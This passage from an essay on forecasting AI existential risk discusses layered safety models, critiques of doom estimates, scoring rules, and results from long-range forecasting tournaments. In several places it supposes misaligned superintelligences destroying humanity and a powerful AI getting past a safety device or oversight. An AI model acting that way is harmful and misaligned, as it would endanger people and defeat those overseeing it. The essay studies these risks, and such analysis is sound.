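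P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. At 90% it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10% it is 66%. Small disagreements about the layers can produce large disagreements about doom, since a range of 5% to 25% for each layer gives a range of 32% to 81% for doom. Cappelen and colleagues use the calculation mainly against optimists, who must be very confident in at least some of the layers to conclude that the risk is negligible.

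The best plan also differs from story to story, so it is hard to find one that works in all of them. Suppose a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. That is good if people are relying on oversight. But Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more likely causes of a worldwide ban. In this case, nobody bans the research because there was no disaster, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accidents that occur as an argument for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

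### Stories nobody told

In a commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not be exhaustive. Humanity might survive among many superintelligences that nobody controls, because they would stop any one of them that tried to take over. He thinks a catch-all story would not help, because nobody could estimate its probability. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom. Adding up specific stories of destruction gives a lower bound, since people will have missed some of those too. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

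In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point about the upper bound and willingly add many superintelligences as a fifth story. If each superintelligence has a 40% chance of being aligned with human values, a single one gives people a 40% chance of getting all the resources. If many of them bargain peacefully, people can expect about 40% of the resources, which a cautious person would prefer. But the superintelligences might fight, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway.

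They doubt that missing stories make much difference. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have experience with parties but not with superintelligence. Dung's product is an upper bound only if the estimates for the four layers are not too pessimistic, and the method does not ensure that.

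Kate Vredenburgh questions whether the layers stop the danger. Some risks accumulate. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually became more fragile until one shock could bring many of them down. Widespread use of fairly weak AI could make societies fragile in the same way, so a technical plateau might not save them. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI systems cause human extinction over hundreds of years, those systems were too powerful for a technical plateau to have occurred. This keeps their definition consistent but makes the probability of a plateau harder to estimate, because scientists would have to know how much slow damage a weak system could do.

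Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the answer can vary for someone who claims to know nothing and gives every layer a 50% chance of working. The best way to oversee a powerful AI may be to use another AI that is aligned, which is impossible if alignment has failed. He therefore cuts the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%, which raises the probability of doom from 6.25% to about 9.4%. A similar argument, that a ban on research is also a kind of oversight, raises it to 10.4%.

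These revisions are not required. Suppose alignment has a probability of 50%, and oversight with aligned AI and oversight without it have a probability of 25% each. If alignment fails, oversight without aligned AI has a probability of 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%, and the probability of doom returns to 6.25%. The probability of doom therefore depends on which possibilities a person who knows nothing chooses to treat as equally likely.

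Grossi's point about unknown stories is stronger. Adding one catch-all story with a 50% chance of working halves the probability of doom to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of working, the probability falls to 0.39%. He concludes that people cannot justify a number or even a range for the probability of doom, only a figure conditional on what the catch-all contains.

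He adds that trying one plan can change the chances of another. He suggests that research funding dried up after accidents at nuclear power stations, and people kept using older, less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban AI research could likewise leave people with outdated methods of oversight when a powerful system arrives. The formula can allow for this because its probabilities are conditional, but its user has to re-estimate the later layers for each plan.

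### Whether choosing scenarios already implies probabilities

The IPCC assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, but it excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as outliers, in effect treating them as unlikely enough to ignore. A government that left the careless rival out of the regret table would be doing the same. Choosing scenarios therefore requires a rough judgment of likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

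The judgment can be very rough, however. One person may include Quarry because they think it 60% likely, and another because they think it 1% likely but the end of the Earth would be bad enough to warrant a column. Neither has to decide whether Quarry is more likely than Errand. A group could try to avoid the judgment by including every scenario consistent with its knowledge, as in a possibilistic forecast, but it could never finish the table for an agent limited only by physical law.

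Choosing a plan implies more about probabilities than choosing the scenarios does. Suppose a government accepts the values in the original four-column table and the equal weights within each pair, wants the best result on average, and decides to build at once. It is then acting as though Errand and Crowd had a combined probability of at least 75%, even if it denies having such a probability in mind. Its critics can argue that 75% is too high without making a forecast of their own.

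## How long-range probability forecasts have fared

A government that acts as though a probability were at least 75% would want to know how accurate such probabilities tend to be. Nobody has scored forecasts of a superintelligence's choices, because no superintelligence has made any choices yet. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of world politics over several decades and forecasts of AI's progress and dangers.

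The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help. If an event's real probability is p, the average score is

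p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

and the second term is zero only when f equals p. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day averages 0.21. Someone equally well calibrated who can tell some of the wet days from the dry ones will do better.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. If an event happens that one forecaster gave a 1% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8, while their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00.

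### Forecasts that nobody could score

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts that might answer this question and commissioned a new study of them, but learned little from either.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures only for other years.

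Hardly any of the forecasters stated probabilities. A record in which half the predictions come true is good if the forecaster gave each one a 50% chance and bad if they gave each one 90%. There was seldom a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct one had been difficult. Most of these exercises had no plan for checking the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

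These are mostly failures of record-keeping, and they don't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. They weaken any argument based on a few famous mistakes or a few famous successes. But Muehlhauser quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent decades scoring experts' predictions, as saying that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits.

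### Bombs and borders

Tetlock had, however, asked a few questions that would take 25 years to resolve. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last of them came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that various countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country.

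The table gives their average Brier scores. In the first comparison, every forecast is 0%. In the second, every forecast is the frequency observed for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Always 0% | Frequency known in hindsight | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
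| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In forecasts covering 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists did no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes.

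This is good evidence that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but the conditions were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and describe their questions as easy ones in a calm period of history. The nuclear result depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

The forecasters were worse at estimating how risk accumulates. A constant risk of 10% every five years implies a risk of 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than a constant risk would imply.

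Nuclear specialists in the 1997 group also put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and non-specialists put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single war in that decade would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average score of 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year questions, against 0.73 for the non-specialists. Nobody knows how close such a war came to happening.

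### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. From June to October they estimated the risks of various disasters and tried to persuade one another.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way around this called reciprocal scoring. Two teams of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other team's median answer, and they earn more the closer they get. If each team expects the other to work hard and answer honestly, its best strategy is to look for the truth. But a team can also do well by making the same mistakes as the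 other team.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put that risk at 12% or above, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or below.

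The arguments changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence carefully. It is less puzzling if they were looking to support what they already thought, knowing that nobody would check their answers for a long time. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Participants also suggested more ordinary reasons, such as slow exchanges in comment threads, and about half the experts dropped out. Whatever the reason, if the shared evidence supports a particular probability, two medians that differ by a factor of eight can't both be close to it.

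Estimates can even depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put it about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 3% into 0.003%.

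### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the level AI systems reached on each of four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
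| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasts in the last row, treated as yes-or-no predictions, have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored better, at 0.25.

The experts were closer on all four tests, but a single surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, explains all four results, so they are not independent evidence. Experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

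Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that present trends will continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the second rule. People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the long-term future was, so the results so far don't show whose estimates for 2100 to believe. More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

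### The reference class problem

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that past cases, theory and the forecaster's own record all fail to justify such a number to a sceptic.

When forecasters estimate a probability from how often something happened in the past, the result depends on which group of cases, or reference class, they count. Car insurers get moderately different results if they count drivers of the same age rather than drivers in the same city, but for AI the choice makes an enormous difference. Humanity looks doomed if we count it among species that met a much more capable competitor, and safe if we count it among societies that adopted a new machine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn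 from either kind of history whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that forecasters have found usable reference classes for events that seemed unprecedented, such as a country leaving the euro.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor allow this exception because it concerns a purely physical system, and they see no comparable theory for AI.

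The exception is narrower than it looks because, as a reader of their essay pointed out, the usual asteroid estimate leaves out human activity. The true risk is lower if people would try to deflect a large asteroid. A superintelligence could deflect an asteroid or aim one at the Earth, so once such an agent exists, even this estimate depends on what it wants.

The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's record. An excellent record of predicting elections is no reason to believe someone who announces that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a hundred million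 forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These figures are so large because most of the questions concern ordinary events, and chance variation in the outcomes hides the difference. A test made up of rare events would work much faster. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events expects about ten of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, probably none will, a result that had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance under the forecaster's figures. Researchers can therefore detect exaggeration of tiny risks in general, but they would still have to show that a forecaster who is careful about lotteries and lightning is also careful about AI.

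Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone. The tournament's later results don't support that preference, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI tests.

### The case for stating a number anyway

A staff member at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the staff member asked by how much. That is a fair question, because a government has to judge likelihoods whether or not it writes them down.

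The reply describes a hypothetical sceptic who gives extinction from AI a one in a million chance. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The example supports using numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "unlikely".

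Numerical forecasts also let people follow a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters could watch Russia's preparations and compare the situation with many earlier wars, and they learned the answer within weeks.

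The reply's final argument is that forecasts make people accountable. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, others have less reason to trust that person's view that AI is overhyped. This works for claims about AI progress but less well for claims about extinction, because in the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to their long-term views. The reply recommends using both probabilities and scenarios.

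### An agent with no precedent

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few facts about each country might have been enough to reproduce the nuclear specialists' forecasts: whether it had a weapons programme, whether it felt that its existence was threatened, and whether other countries could reassure it or pressure it into stopping. The specialists could judge these from decades of each country's behaviour. A superintelligence limited only by physical law can, by definition, do anything physically possible, and it may be impossible to pressure, but nobody has a comparable history from which to learn what it wants.

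The studies are more relevant to what people do before a superintelligence exists than to what it does afterwards. For example, forecasters have answered questions similar to whether governments will agree to restrict AI research. Someone with a good record on treaties might deserve some trust on that question, and therefore on how likely a superintelligence is to exist at all, but should get very little on what it would choose to do. The two simple rules that beat individual forecasters don't help predict its choices either, because an agent that has never acted has no present behaviour or trend to extend.

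Scenarios have no better record, because a scenario without a probability can't have a Brier score. Researchers could instead compare the decisions of organisations that used scenarios with those of similar organisations that didn't, but neither Muehlhauser's review nor the tournament includes such a comparison.

Bounding arguments are easier to score, since ruling something out amounts to a forecast of 0%. Conservation of energy has a better record than any forecaster. Arguments that add assumptions to physical laws have done worse, including the mistaken case for sleeping civilisations. Some unproved conjectures have also done worse, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI models refuted in October 2026. Even the best-tested law doesn't assign probabilities to the actions it permits, so it provides no forecast of them to score.
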